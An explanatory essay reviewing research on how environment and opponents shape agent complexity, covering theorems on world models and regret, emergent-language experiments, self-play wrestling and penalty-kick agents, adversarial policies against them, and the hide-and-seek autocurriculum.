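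The theorem has a consequence for description length. A fixed algorithm turns the policy into the model, so

K(model) ≤ K(policy) + c,

where c is the length of the algorithm. An agent that is competent at enough deep goals therefore has to be about as complex as the model that one can extract from it. This is a minimum of the kind that the earlier inequality for trained weights lacked. How high it is depends on the world. A model of what happens when Black places a stone in Go is no longer than the rules, but a model of what Black will see next also has to predict White's reply. The theorem covers a White that plays with fixed probabilities, but not one that is still learning.

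The theorem gives some support to the requirement claim, since an agent needs a detailed model of a complicated world to do well at a wide range of tasks in it. But the goals in the proof are simple either-or tasks for a single agent. Richens and colleagues point out that such tasks could explain abilities that other researchers attribute to special pressures such as uncertain resources or a complicated social life. On their account, the need to reach many distant goals reliably is what matters, and an agent can face that need in quite a plain environment.

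The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't cover environments the agent only partly observes, which include most real ones. An agent that has to adapt to changes in its environment needs to know more than one that only faces new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues show this by combining their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt. For example, if two features of the world always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which causes the other, until something interferes with one of them.

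### A simple agent in a complex environment

Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*. They prove a performance guarantee for a very simple learning agent in any environment, including those with infinitely many states. The size of the environment does not appear in the guarantee.

Their agent keeps a short summary of its situation instead of its whole history, and updates the summary by a fixed rule. It also keeps a table with one number for each combination of summary and action. Each number is an estimate of how much reward will follow, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. It starts with high estimates and adds a bonus for combinations it has tried less often, which leads it to explore. As it gains experience, it plans further ahead.

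The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of some reference policy over T steps:

Regret(T) ≤ (120√(SA log 2T²) + 5τ) T^(4/5) + 3ΔT + smaller terms.

S is the number of possible summaries and A is the number of actions. τ is the averaging time of the reference policy, roughly how long one must watch it before its average reward becomes clear. Δ, the distortion, measures what the summary leaves out. It is the largest difference, between any two histories with the same summary, in the reward that the best policy could still collect.

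An agent performs well, in this sense, if it does nearly as well as policies that can be assessed within a reasonable time, apart from a loss that depends on the distortion, Δ. The time needed to match a policy grows with τ⁵, where τ is the time needed to assess it, so a policy that takes ten times as long to assess may take 100,000 times as long to match. In the long run, the agent loses at most 4Δ per step compared with the best possible policy. If the summary keeps everything relevant, Δ is zero and the agent eventually does as well as any agent could, but if it leaves out something important, the bound may be too loose to guarantee anything.

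A small example in the paper shows that the agent performs well but the guarantee is weak. The agent runs a service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Slow service costs nothing and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Fast service costs $0.50 and always finishes in one step. The chance that a new customer arrives depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, so a single slow service damages the station's reputation for a long time. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, so its table has four entries.

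Constant fast service earns $0.50 per step, the maximum, while constant slow service earns about $0.09. Two agents with more conventional designs start with slow service and never leave it. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it will stay the same. The other tries fast service only occasionally, which doesn't repair the reputation, so it sees no benefit. The agent with the four-entry table eventually learns to do better than both, although it has no record of the reputation.

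The theorem does not explain this success. Restoring a damaged reputation takes twelve fast services, or about 120 steps when customers are rare, and costs the station roughly $50 in lost income. Two histories with the same summary can therefore differ in value by about $50. The theorem's guarantee then allows a loss of several times that amount per step, so it rules out nothing useful. The paper warns that results of this type "tend to be very weak". The agent's learning schedule also had to be adjusted for the example, because the agent learned extremely slowly with the schedule used in the proof.

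The two theorems are compatible because they define success differently. Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible one across a range of deep goals. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou consider a single reward and lower the standard the agent must meet according to what its summary leaves out. Constant fast service is the best policy at the station under many laws of arrival, so one cannot infer the law from the policy. If the agent also had to achieve goals such as "at least three of the next ten customers arrive straight away, or fewer than three do", it would have to learn how reputation affects arrivals, which a four-entry table could not hold.

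An agent may also need to be more complex while it is learning than afterwards. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) measure an agent's size as the number of internal states it can be in, counting everything it stores, including its memory and parameters. By their definition, an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could produce its future behaviour stops falling. At the service station, the learning agent has to store estimates and counts, but an agent that had permanently settled on fast service would need only one state.

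### Difficulty depends on the task

If the same world can require a great deal of an agent or almost nothing, its complexity is a poor guide to its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proposes judging an environment's difficulty by the policies that do well in it. He estimates the description length of many policies and records how much reward each collects. He considers an environment easy if many simple policies do well in it, and difficult otherwise.

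He avoids the more obvious measure, the description length of an environment's rules. Earlier work used it to set the difficulty of items in an intelligence test, and he calls the result unsatisfactory. A very complex environment can be easy if a very simple policy earns a high reward in it, and very simple rules can produce extremely intricate problems.

If a warehouse robot is rewarded for reaching the loading door, it can follow a painted line on the floor and ignore the million parcels that workers rearrange every night. If it is rewarded for fetching whichever parcel a customer names, it needs a record of where the parcels are or some way of searching for them. Only the reward differs between the two cases. Hernández-Orallo counts the reward as part of the environment, so for him these are two environments. That definition makes the requirement claim easier to defend, but it also makes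 it a claim about tasks, so a designer could not meet its conditions just by adding parcels.

Counting the policies that do well also indicates how long a blind search would take. If one in eight of all ten-bit programs does well, trying programs at random finds one in about eight tries on average. If the shortest successful program has 40 bits, a search that starts with the shortest programs may have to try about a trillion. Training a neural network is a different kind of search, and this measure doesn't always match its difficulty. Nim would be fairly easy by this measure, but self-play training struggled with it.

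### Richer terrain and better bodies

Few experiments have varied the environment while holding most other things constant. In an early one, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained walkers on obstacle courses, where they learned to jump and crouch. The walkers learned faster when the hurdles became gradually higher along the course than when easy and hard hurdles were mixed throughout. When faced with changes that neither group had met in training, such as different friction or a slope, walkers trained on hurdles also tended to cope better than those trained on flat ground. This second result is more relevant here because it suggests that varied terrain gave the walkers something more general than a response to each obstacle.

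In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies of separate populations of simulated agents on flat ground, on ground with hills and obstacles, and on that varied ground with the added task of pushing a box to a target. Each run began with 576 bodies made of a head and jointed limbs, and every body learned to move from scratch by reinforcement learning. The bodies then competed in groups of four, and the winner of each group produced a slightly altered descendant, which also learned from scratch. A run tried about 4,000 bodies in all.

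The researchers then gave the best bodies from each environment untrained networks and set them eight tasks, including climbing a slope and handling a ball. On most of these tasks, bodies from the richest environment learned to do better than bodies from flat ground. Since every network started untrained, the advantage must have been in the bodies, which were more stable and used energy more efficiently. This is evidence that the environment shapes what later learning can achieve, which is one version of the requirement claim. It doesn't show whether the complexity of the world or of the task made the difference, because the richest environment had both rougher ground and an extra job.

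### Codes that carry little more than the task needs

A more precise test is possible when we can calculate how much information a task requires. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, trained pairs of neural networks to solve a problem by sending messages. The networks started without a language and received no instruction about what a message should mean.

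In the first game, one network (the sender) sees a number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits to write. The other (the receiver) sees the last k bits and has to reproduce the whole number after receiving a single symbol from the sender. There are 1,024 symbols, so the sender could always transmit the entire number, but the receiver needs only the 8 − k bits that it can't see. If it sees five bits, for example, eight different symbols are enough.

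In successful pairs, the information in the messages stayed close to this minimum and rose each time the researchers hid another bit from the receiver. The sender saw the same numbers throughout, so the increase came from what the receiver lacked. In a second game, the researchers divided images of two handwritten digits into 2 to 100 classes. The sender again conveyed little more than the class, although the images contained far more detail.

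When a pair of networks started with a code that carried more information than necessary, the amount fell towards the minimum during training, and when the pair started with less, the amount rose. This is evidence against the explanation that the networks stop at the first code that works and never discover a richer one. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the difficulty of keeping two networks coordinated on a complicated code. The pull towards the minimum was also stronger when training forced the sender to choose more sharply between separate symbols.

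The exception is when the receiver already sees the whole number. The sender's messages still carried considerable information about the number, although the receiver did not need them. When the researchers shuffled the messages, the receiver did just as well as before, which shows that it was ignoring them. With no communication, nothing pushed the sender towards a simpler code. An environment can therefore require very little of an agent and still leave a good deal of unnecessary structure in it, provided that the structure does no harm.

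These results cover only pairs that succeeded at the game, and with one of the three training methods only about a fifth of the runs succeeded. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) generated a much wider range of codes by varying the training settings, and found a correlation of 0.57 between task success and the entropy of the messages. The paper does not call this strict minimisation, and it recommends more investigation before the earlier claim is accepted or rejected. Entropy also measures only the messages. The networks that produced them could still be complicated, because recognising handwritten digits takes more than choosing between two labels.

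Kharitonov and colleagues draw a practical conclusion close to the requirement claim. Researchers who want agents to develop rich languages "must face them with varied challenges that truly demand them". More detailed images alone would not be enough, because the sender can leave out whatever the receiver doesn't need.

### When the world contains the agent

All of these results treat the agent and its environment as separate. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent can never learn everything and does best by continuing to adapt. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* makes this precise by placing the agent inside the environment. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours, and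 patterns can carry out any computation. An agent there is a pattern in a finite region, and the rest of the grid is always larger.

The paper does not specify a task for such an agent. It proposes a general objective called interactivity, which uses description length:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Behaviour here includes what the agent observes as well as what it does. To score high on interactivity, an agent needs a future that is complex on its own but predictable from its past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future has a short description with or without the past. An agent that behaves randomly also scores close to zero, because its future has a long description either way. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that more capacity allows more interactivity. For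 a practical version of the measure, based on prediction errors, it also proves that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best achievable score.

The experiment that goes with these proofs has almost no environment. The agent observes only its own previous actions and has to keep producing behaviour that it can learn to predict but cannot predict yet. Networks with only linear layers kept doing this with actions that resembled a slowly changing wave, and deeper ones scored higher. Networks with the usual non-linear layers ended up producing actions with no predictable structure. The difficulty of the task grows with the agent, because the agent's own learning creates it. This suggests that a demanding problem can arise without a complex world, although producing waves is far from being highly capable in any ordinary sense.

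None of this sets an upper limit on an agent's complexity in ordinary training, where the simulator doesn't contain the agent. The physical world contains both a Go program and its simulator, but it is too large to limit in practice how complex the program can become by playing Go.

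## How an opponent makes a simple environment harder: the simulated wrestling and penalty-kick experiments

Self-play had already produced strong backgammon and Go players when Bansal and colleagues tested, in 2017, whether it would also work for balance and movement, where an agent has to control a body. They devised four games with short rules, trained pairs of agents in them and examined what the agents learned to do.

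### Four games and two bodies

All four games take place in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies. Each agent's body is either a four-legged ant with eight motorised joints or a humanoid with 17. The humanoid falls over within a few steps if it moves its joints at random.

In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face, and each has to reach a goal behind the other. The first to arrive receives a reward of +1,000 and the other receives −1,000. If neither arrives, both receive −1,000.

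You Shall Not Pass uses the same world, but one agent, the blocker, has to stop the other, the runner. If the runner gets through, it receives +1,000 and the blocker receives −1,000. If the runner fails, it receives −1,000, and the blocker receives +1,000 if it is still standing at the end and nothing if it isn't.

Sumo takes place in a round ring. An agent receives +1,000 for knocking its opponent to the ground or pushing it out, and the loser receives −1,000. Both agents also receive −1,000 for a draw, so avoiding each other scores as badly as losing.

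Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out with a goal six units wide. The winner again receives a reward of 1,000 and the loser receives minus 1,000. The goalkeeper loses at once if it goes more than three units from the goal. A successful goalkeeper earns another 500 if it touched the ball and another 500 if it is still standing. Bansal and colleagues added these two bonuses to make the defending look more realistic.

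Each agent observes the angles and speeds of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and its opponent's position and joint angles. The humanoid also receives details such as how its mass is distributed. Wrestlers observe each agent's distance from the edge of the ring and the time left, and shoot-out agents observe where the ball is relative to themselves and the goal.

### From walking to winning

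The policies are small neural networks with one or two layers of 128 units. The policies for Sumo and Kick and Defend have a memory of recent steps, because networks without memory did badly in these games. Bansal and colleagues trained the policies with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method.

1. The agents play many games in parallel, for a total of 409,600 time steps. At each step the network gives an average and a spread for every joint's action, and the agent draws its actual movement at random from that range.
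2. A second network predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The difference between its prediction and the reward that did follow gives each action an advantage A, which is positive if things went better than predicted.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights in the direction given by the average of A ∇log π(a | o). Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and ∇log π is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less.
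4. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than it was during the games, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising it, and a similar limit applies to lowering the others. This keeps the policy from changing too much on the evidence of one batch of games. The agents then play new games with the new policy.

The difficulty is that the result comes only at the end of a game, and an untrained agent almost never wins. A kicker has to reach the ball and send it past a goalkeeper before it receives a single positive reward. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a reward for movement and gradually replaced it with the reward for winning:

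r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) 1[t = T] R.

In this formula, s_t is the movement reward at step t, R is the result of the game, and T is the last step. The term 1[t = T] equals 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The factor α_t starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 during training. Suppose a humanoid stands for 100 steps, at 5 points a step, and then wins. At the start of training, it earns 500 points for standing and none for the win. When α_t has fallen to 0.5, it earns 250 for standing and 500 for the win, and when α_t reaches 0, it earns nothing for standing. α_t took 500 rounds to reach 0 in most of the games and 1,000 in Kick and Defend, typically 10 to 15% of training.

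The movement rewards came from earlier work on teaching simulated bodies to walk. A runner earned points for forward speed and for staying upright, and lost points for strong joint actions, hard impacts and distance from its goal. For Sumo, OpenAI explains, the researchers removed the reward for speed and penalised distance from the centre of the ring. A kicker also lost points for its distance from the ball and for the ball's distance from the goal. The agents earned no points specifically for ducking, dodging or pushing.

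To see how much these rewards mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept the movement reward until the end, on top of the reward for winning. These agents lost to the first group by a clear margin. The wrestlers just stood and moved towards the centre, the goalkeeper stayed upright but didn't defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. So the movement reward alone doesn't explain the later behaviours. But both groups trained against opponents that were also learning, so the comparison shows the benefit of dropping the movement reward and doesn't test the effect of having an opponent.

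### Choosing opponents from the past

When Bansal and colleagues used self-play with each agent facing the latest version of the other, one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. This is probably because the weaker agent then loses whatever it does. If its better and worse actions all end in a reward of −1,000, the advantages contain almost no information about what to change.

They had more success with opponents from the past. Before each game, the program picked an old version of the opponent at random, so an agent had to keep beating styles of play that it had met earlier. To find out how far back to go, they trained four wrestlers for each body. If the latest version has the number v, each wrestler met opponents drawn evenly from the versions between δv and v, with a different value of δ for each. The four then played one another, with these average win rates:

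| Opponents during training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Last fifth of the history (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Later half of the history (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best alternative depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an early humanoid falls over by itself. If so, games against very early humanoids would be largely wasted. The humanoid trained against versions from the whole history lost 54% of its games, about as many as the one trained against only the latest version (53%), and won more often only because it drew less.

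The win rates come from 30 snapshots of each wrestler at different points in its training, with 800 games for each pairing. But each rule had only one training run, and Bansal and colleagues observed elsewhere that different random seeds led to different behaviour, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Later work supports the general result. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to box. A boxer trained against opponents from its whole history won 62% of its bouts against one trained only against the latest opponent. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains agents against the latest opponent in 60 to 80% of games and older ones in the rest.

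Even with past versions of their opponents to train against, the 2017 agents came to specialize in beating those opponents after very long training, and did worse against agents trained from a different random start. Bansal and colleagues responded by training three policies together, each of which could face past or current versions of the others. For humanoid wrestlers, the best policy from such a group clearly beat the best of three trained separately. For ants it made little difference, perhaps because ants from different runs wrestled in much the same way.

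### Ducking, charging and stepping aside

In Run to Goal, the ants learned to brace themselves, block their opponent and topple it with their legs. The humanoids mostly ran past each other at speed and tried to recover their balance when they collided. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise an arm, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it.

Some of the humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked their opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler learned to charge while the other stepped out of the way at the edge of the ring. Kickers learned to approach a ball placed in varying positions and kick it high. Close to the ball, they also moved quickly left and right, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as a feint. The goalkeeper responded to the kicker's movements and used its arms and legs to stop the ball.

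Most of these behaviours are emergent, though the goalkeeper is a partial exception because of its bonus for touching the ball.

The runner's ducking resembles a skill in earlier work by Heess and colleagues, whose simulated walkers learned to crouch under platforms. A designer placed those platforms, whereas the runner's obstacle was a second agent that had learned to block it. This suggests that an opponent contributes more by supplying problems that nobody has to design than by bringing out skills that designed terrain never could. Unlike a fixed platform, an opponent also changes the problem as the agent improves, because the blocker has a reason to try something else once the runner can duck.

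### The wind test

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the skills were of any use outside the games. They took a humanoid wrestler, set the part of its observations that described the opponent to zero, and exposed it to simulated wind. After 50 steps to settle, a gust struck every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its force at each step in between. They measured how long the agent lasted before it fell or left the ring, up to a limit of 500 steps. For comparison, they used a humanoid that had learned to walk on its own, with the same type of network and the same training algorithm. The averages over 200 attempts were:

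| Force of each gust | Sumo agent (steps) | Walking agent (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walker in the weakest wind, but only 28 steps longer in the strongest. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 146 steps in the weakest wind. OpenAI's announcement overstates the difference by describing walkers as falling over "immediately". Even in the strongest wind, walkers lasted an average of 45 steps after the first gust, and in the weakest they lasted 129.

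This is real transfer, since the wrestler had never experienced wind, but it is weaker evidence that the opponent made the difference. Sumo had taught the wrestler to stay on its feet while being pushed, whereas the walker had learned to move forward with nothing in its way. A more informative comparison would be with an agent trained alone to stand while a program pushed it at random. If that agent had coped with the wind equally well, the benefit would have come from the pushing, which doesn't require an opponent that learns.

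### How much the opponent contributed

Bansal and colleagues judged from videos that the behaviour was more complex than the environment, and that judgement depends partly on what looks complex to people. An arm raised at the right moment looks like blocking to someone who knows football, regardless of what the network computes. Rho and colleagues came closer to a measurement when they trained ants and humanoid robots with a small set of separate skills, such as turning, pushing and punching. A language model described videos of each skill, and the researchers measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. For both bodies, the skills learned through competitive games were about twice as varied as those from the best method that trained a single agent without a game.

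The advantage in this result could come from having a goal as much as from having an opponent. The single-agent methods rewarded agents for behaving in distinguishable ways but gave them no task, while the agents in the games had both a task and a similar reward for distinct skills. Greater variety also doesn't necessarily mean greater complexity.

The environment is also more complex than its rules. The rules of Sumo fit into two sentences, but a complete description of the bare environment includes a body with 17 motors and the physics simulator, with its treatment of joints, friction and collisions. Go's rules, by contrast, describe its environment completely. The memory layer of a wrestler's network has roughly 130,000 weights, about half a megabyte at 32 bits each, and the code for a physics simulator could easily be larger. By this crude measure of length, it is not obvious that the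 agent is more complex than its environment.

It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that a small addition to the environment brought out a far wider range of behaviour than walking did, much of which the body and the physics already made possible. The walker and the wrestler have the same body and the same physics, so their environments differ only in the ring, the second body and the rule for winning. Rho and colleagues point out that such rules take only a few lines of code.

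Bansal and colleagues also designed more than the rules. Early in training, they rewarded the agents for standing up, approaching the ball and staying near the middle of the ring. In Kick and Defend, the agents never learned to kick if the starting positions varied too much from the beginning, and they learned to kick from only one position if the positions never varied, so the team solved this by increasing the variation gradually. The opponent may provide what they call a natural curriculum, but in these games it worked only after a designed curriculum had taught the agents to move.

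Designers of later systems have kept such preparation. *HARL-A* (2025), a set of training environments for competing robots, teaches a four-legged robot to walk and then to push a block out of a ring before it introduces an opponent. Yin and colleagues recorded professional boxers, which gave them about 30 minutes of movement after mirroring. Their agents learned to reproduce these movements, then practised against an opponent that stood still before starting self-play. Agents that skipped the practice stage landed 5% of their punches, compared with 69% for the full system. Agents that controlled all 29 joints directly, without using the recordings, lost every bout against the full system and had great trouble balancing.

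Recordings of people aren't always necessary, though. Rho and colleagues trained the same model of robot to box without them, and it learned to walk, punch and raise its arms in a guard. This shows that the need for human examples depends on the training method as well as on how hard the body is to control. The two boxing games have different rules, so the results don't show which approach is better.

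The main thing missing from the 2017 experiments is a version of the same games with an opponent that doesn't learn. Yin and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with boxers. A boxer trained only against a fixed opponent lost about 70% of its bouts to one trained by self-play against its latest version, and 75% to one trained by self-play against its past versions. It also landed only 23% of its punches, compared with 35% and 42% for the other two. Training against an opponent that learns therefore appears to help more than training against a fixed one, at least for beating other trained boxers.

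Competition can make an agent much better at the skills a game requires, but Rho and colleagues describe the range of skills their agents can learn as "bounded by the skills required by the game". A boxing robot, for instance, is unlikely to learn to handle objects with its fingers.

### Opponents that win from the ground

Bansal and colleagues released their trained agents, so others could test them against opponents they hadn't trained against. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze each agent's policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. This attacker could play against its victim but couldn't inspect the victim's network. It used the same learning algorithm as the original agents and was rewarded only for winning, with no separate reward for walking. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1.36 billion used to train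 the victims.

In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the original blocker against the same runner. The new blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Under the 2017 rewards, the runner would still have lost, but a blocker on the ground would have received 0 instead of +1,000, so the original training gave blockers little reason to try this.

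To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false observation in which the blocker always stayed in a typical starting position. This masked runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker. It could still run well, and had been losing because of how it responded to seeing the blocker. Against the original blocker, the masked runner did worse than before and lost 78% of its games. The runner had therefore learned something useful from watching its opponent, but depending on the opponent's movements also made it easy to disrupt.

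Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the collapse. Opponents that moved at random or let their joints go limp must also have been unfamiliar to the runner, yet they won less than 1% of games. The same was true in Sumo. In Kick and Defend, however, goalkeepers like these won 30 to 50% of the time, so kickers whose skill looked impressive on video often missed an almost undefended goal.

Wrestlers were harder to beat because an attacker that lay down would lose at once, so the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid wrestlers fell over while trying to tackle its kneeling opponent and lost 88% of its games. The other two lost 62% and 45%, less often than they lost to the best ordinary opponent. The attack worked badly on ants. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an ant's joint positions are only 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid, which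 gives an attacker fewer ways to create a confusing observation.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* independently repeated the experiment and got broadly similar results. The new attackers won 71% of games as the blocker and up to 81% as the goalkeeper. They won 70%, 12% and 36% of games against the three humanoid wrestlers, and had no success against ants. Masking again protected the runner but made agents in the other games play much worse. These agents observe the opponent's position relative to their own, so a masked opponent seems to move along with them.

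Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against its attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the attacker forgot how to play against the original blocker. Practising against both preserved most of its old skill, although the original blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. A second attacker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first but, unlike the first, had to trip the runner up. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, even though it still lost.

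The retest is better evidence of whether a simple environment had produced highly capable agents than of how complex those agents were, since a policy can be both intricate and fragile. A human footballer who could sprint past good defenders would not collapse on seeing one lying on the grass. The runner played well against the kinds of opponent it had met in self-play, and against limp and random ones, but not against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. Gleave describes this as strong average performance combined with an extremely poor worst case. Win rates among agents from the same training process therefore can't show how robust their skills are, because those agents have all learned to play in much the same style.

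Training against a wider range of opponents makes an agent harder to exploit, up to a point. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) repeated the attack in two much simpler games. In one, where two players on a grid try to tag each other with a beam of light, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million, although some agents resisted. In the other, a pushing game, attacks succeeded only after the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other symbols that had no effect on the game. This fits the idea that an agent becomes easier to mislead as it observes more of what its opponent does. Training against a population of opponents made the attacks slower, and in the tagging game larger populations generally gave more protection. However, every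 opponent trains for as long as the agent, so a population of 80 takes 81 times as much computation as self-play.

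## How strategies build on one another: the hide-and-seek experiment

In the 2017 games, one skill sometimes led to another, as when the runner learned to duck under the blocker's arm. Leibo and colleagues call a longer chain of this kind an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks that arises because learning agents keep changing the problem for one another. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes one in detail, which arose when OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The researchers also varied the world the teams played in, so the experiment tests how much the environment itself matters when the opponents are learning.

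### The rules of the game

The game takes place on a flat floor in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Bansal and colleagues had used for wrestling. Before each game, a program generates new rooms and fixed walls, then adds three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, one to three hiders and one to three seekers. An agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object and drag it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

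An agent sees objects and other agents only when they are in front of it and nothing blocks its view. A range sensor also measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction around it. The agents' bodies are simple balls, so they don't have to learn to balance and don't need the movement rewards that the wrestlers started with.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, nobody earns anything and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A well-hidden agent therefore loses points when a teammate is in view, so it has a reason to help that teammate. The only other reward term is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing directly for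 using boxes, ramps or locks.

### Six stages

The teams went through six stages, which Baker and colleagues date by the number of games (episodes) played:

1. At first, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders to run away. A seeker can spot a running hider from across the floor, so the hiders have a reason to look for better protection.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders build shelters. They use the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls, and lock them in place. Chasing no longer helps the seekers.
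3. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. A shelter is no longer enough by itself.
4. Only about 10 million episodes later, the hiders respond by taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they build.
5. After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp to get on top of the box, and ride the box to the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing.
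6. The hiders then learn to lock the spare boxes as well before they build their shelter.

*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) puts the whole sequence of strategies at 115 billion steps, or about 480 million episodes.

The bare environment stayed the same, but each stage changed the effective environment and therefore the value of particular actions. Locking a spare box wastes preparation time in stage 2 but is essential in stage 6. A seeker gains little from moving a ramp until a hider is behind a barrier. The sequence is therefore an autocurriculum, not just a list of skills in the order the agents found them.

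The intervals between stages differ greatly. Ramp defence probably came quickly because the hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes, and could do the same with ramps. Box surfing took another 270 million episodes, perhaps because a seeker has to fetch a box, climb the right ramp, get onto the box, hold on to it and steer, and gets no reward until it can see into the shelter.

Rewards alone would not have revealed these stages. OpenAI's announcement of the experiment explains that the reward in a competitive game can't show whether both sides are improving or neither is. The win rates of the 2017 wrestlers had the same weakness. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the agents moved each type of object and how many objects they had locked by the end of the preparation phase. The number of locked ramps jumps when ramp defence begins, and the number of locked boxes rises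 when the hiders start to prevent surfing. The pattern held over three independent training runs. Still, the division into six stages is the researchers' interpretation of the curves and videos, and another observer might have divided them differently.

### Fewer stages in a plainer world

In further runs, Baker and colleagues made the world less varied while keeping the amount of experience per update the same. In the full game, the team sizes, boxes, starting places and walls all vary between episodes. With fixed teams and boxes but random walls and starting places, all six stages still appeared. Without walls, the agents reached four stages in one setting and two in another. When the starting places were fixed as well, they reached two.

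All these agents had opponents that were learning, so if only opponents mattered, taking away the walls would have made little difference. The result therefore counts against a simple reading of the 2017 exception, in which competition supplies the complexity and the environment can be almost anything. The teams and boxes did not need to vary as long as the walls did.

It is less clear why the walls matter. Removing them makes the games more alike, but also takes away solid objects that the agents can use. A hider in a corner needs only a box or two to close itself in, whereas one on an open floor has to build every side of its shelter. Separating these explanations would require a world with walls in the same place in every game, which the comparison doesn't include. The closest is a smaller world that needs less computation, which Baker and colleagues built for other tests. It has a single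 room in one corner of a square floor. Agents there got as far as ramp defence, but that world differs from the full game in several other ways.

Some of the comparisons also change more than one feature. The version that produced only two stages differs from the full game in its teams, boxes, walls and starting places, so the researchers can't attribute the loss of four stages to any one of them. A missing stage might have appeared with longer training. The number of stages also doesn't measure complexity, because two agents that have both reached stage 2 may have policies of very different length.

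Variety may matter because it rules out memorised solutions. A team can learn one sequence of movements if the layout never changes, but with new walls in every game it needs a policy that responds to what it sees, for example by finding and closing the gaps in each room. Baker and colleagues found that less varied worlds sometimes led to cruder strategies, such as running away while holding a box as a shield.

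The length of the environment's description does not predict these differences well. A program that places walls at random can be only slightly longer than one that leaves the floor empty, yet adding random walls raised the number of stages from two to six when the teams and boxes were fixed. Other small changes to the rules greatly affected the speed of learning. Training took far more episodes when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. The minimum number of long boxes, which make better barriers than square ones, also had a large effect on how many episodes training took.

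### How much depended on the training

Agents in the same world could also reach fewer stages if they were trained with smaller batches. The learning algorithm averages over a batch of experience before each change to the network's weights, and the standard batch size was 64,000. According to OpenAI, agents trained with batches of 32,000 or more needed roughly the same number of episodes to reach ramp defence, although larger batches took much less time because the computers could work in parallel. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached that stage within the allotted episodes.

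A likely reason is noise. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an average over 16,000 samples has twice the error of one over 64,000. The first time a seeker gets over a wall, that success is one event among thousands of failures, and in a noisy average it may have no lasting effect on the policy.

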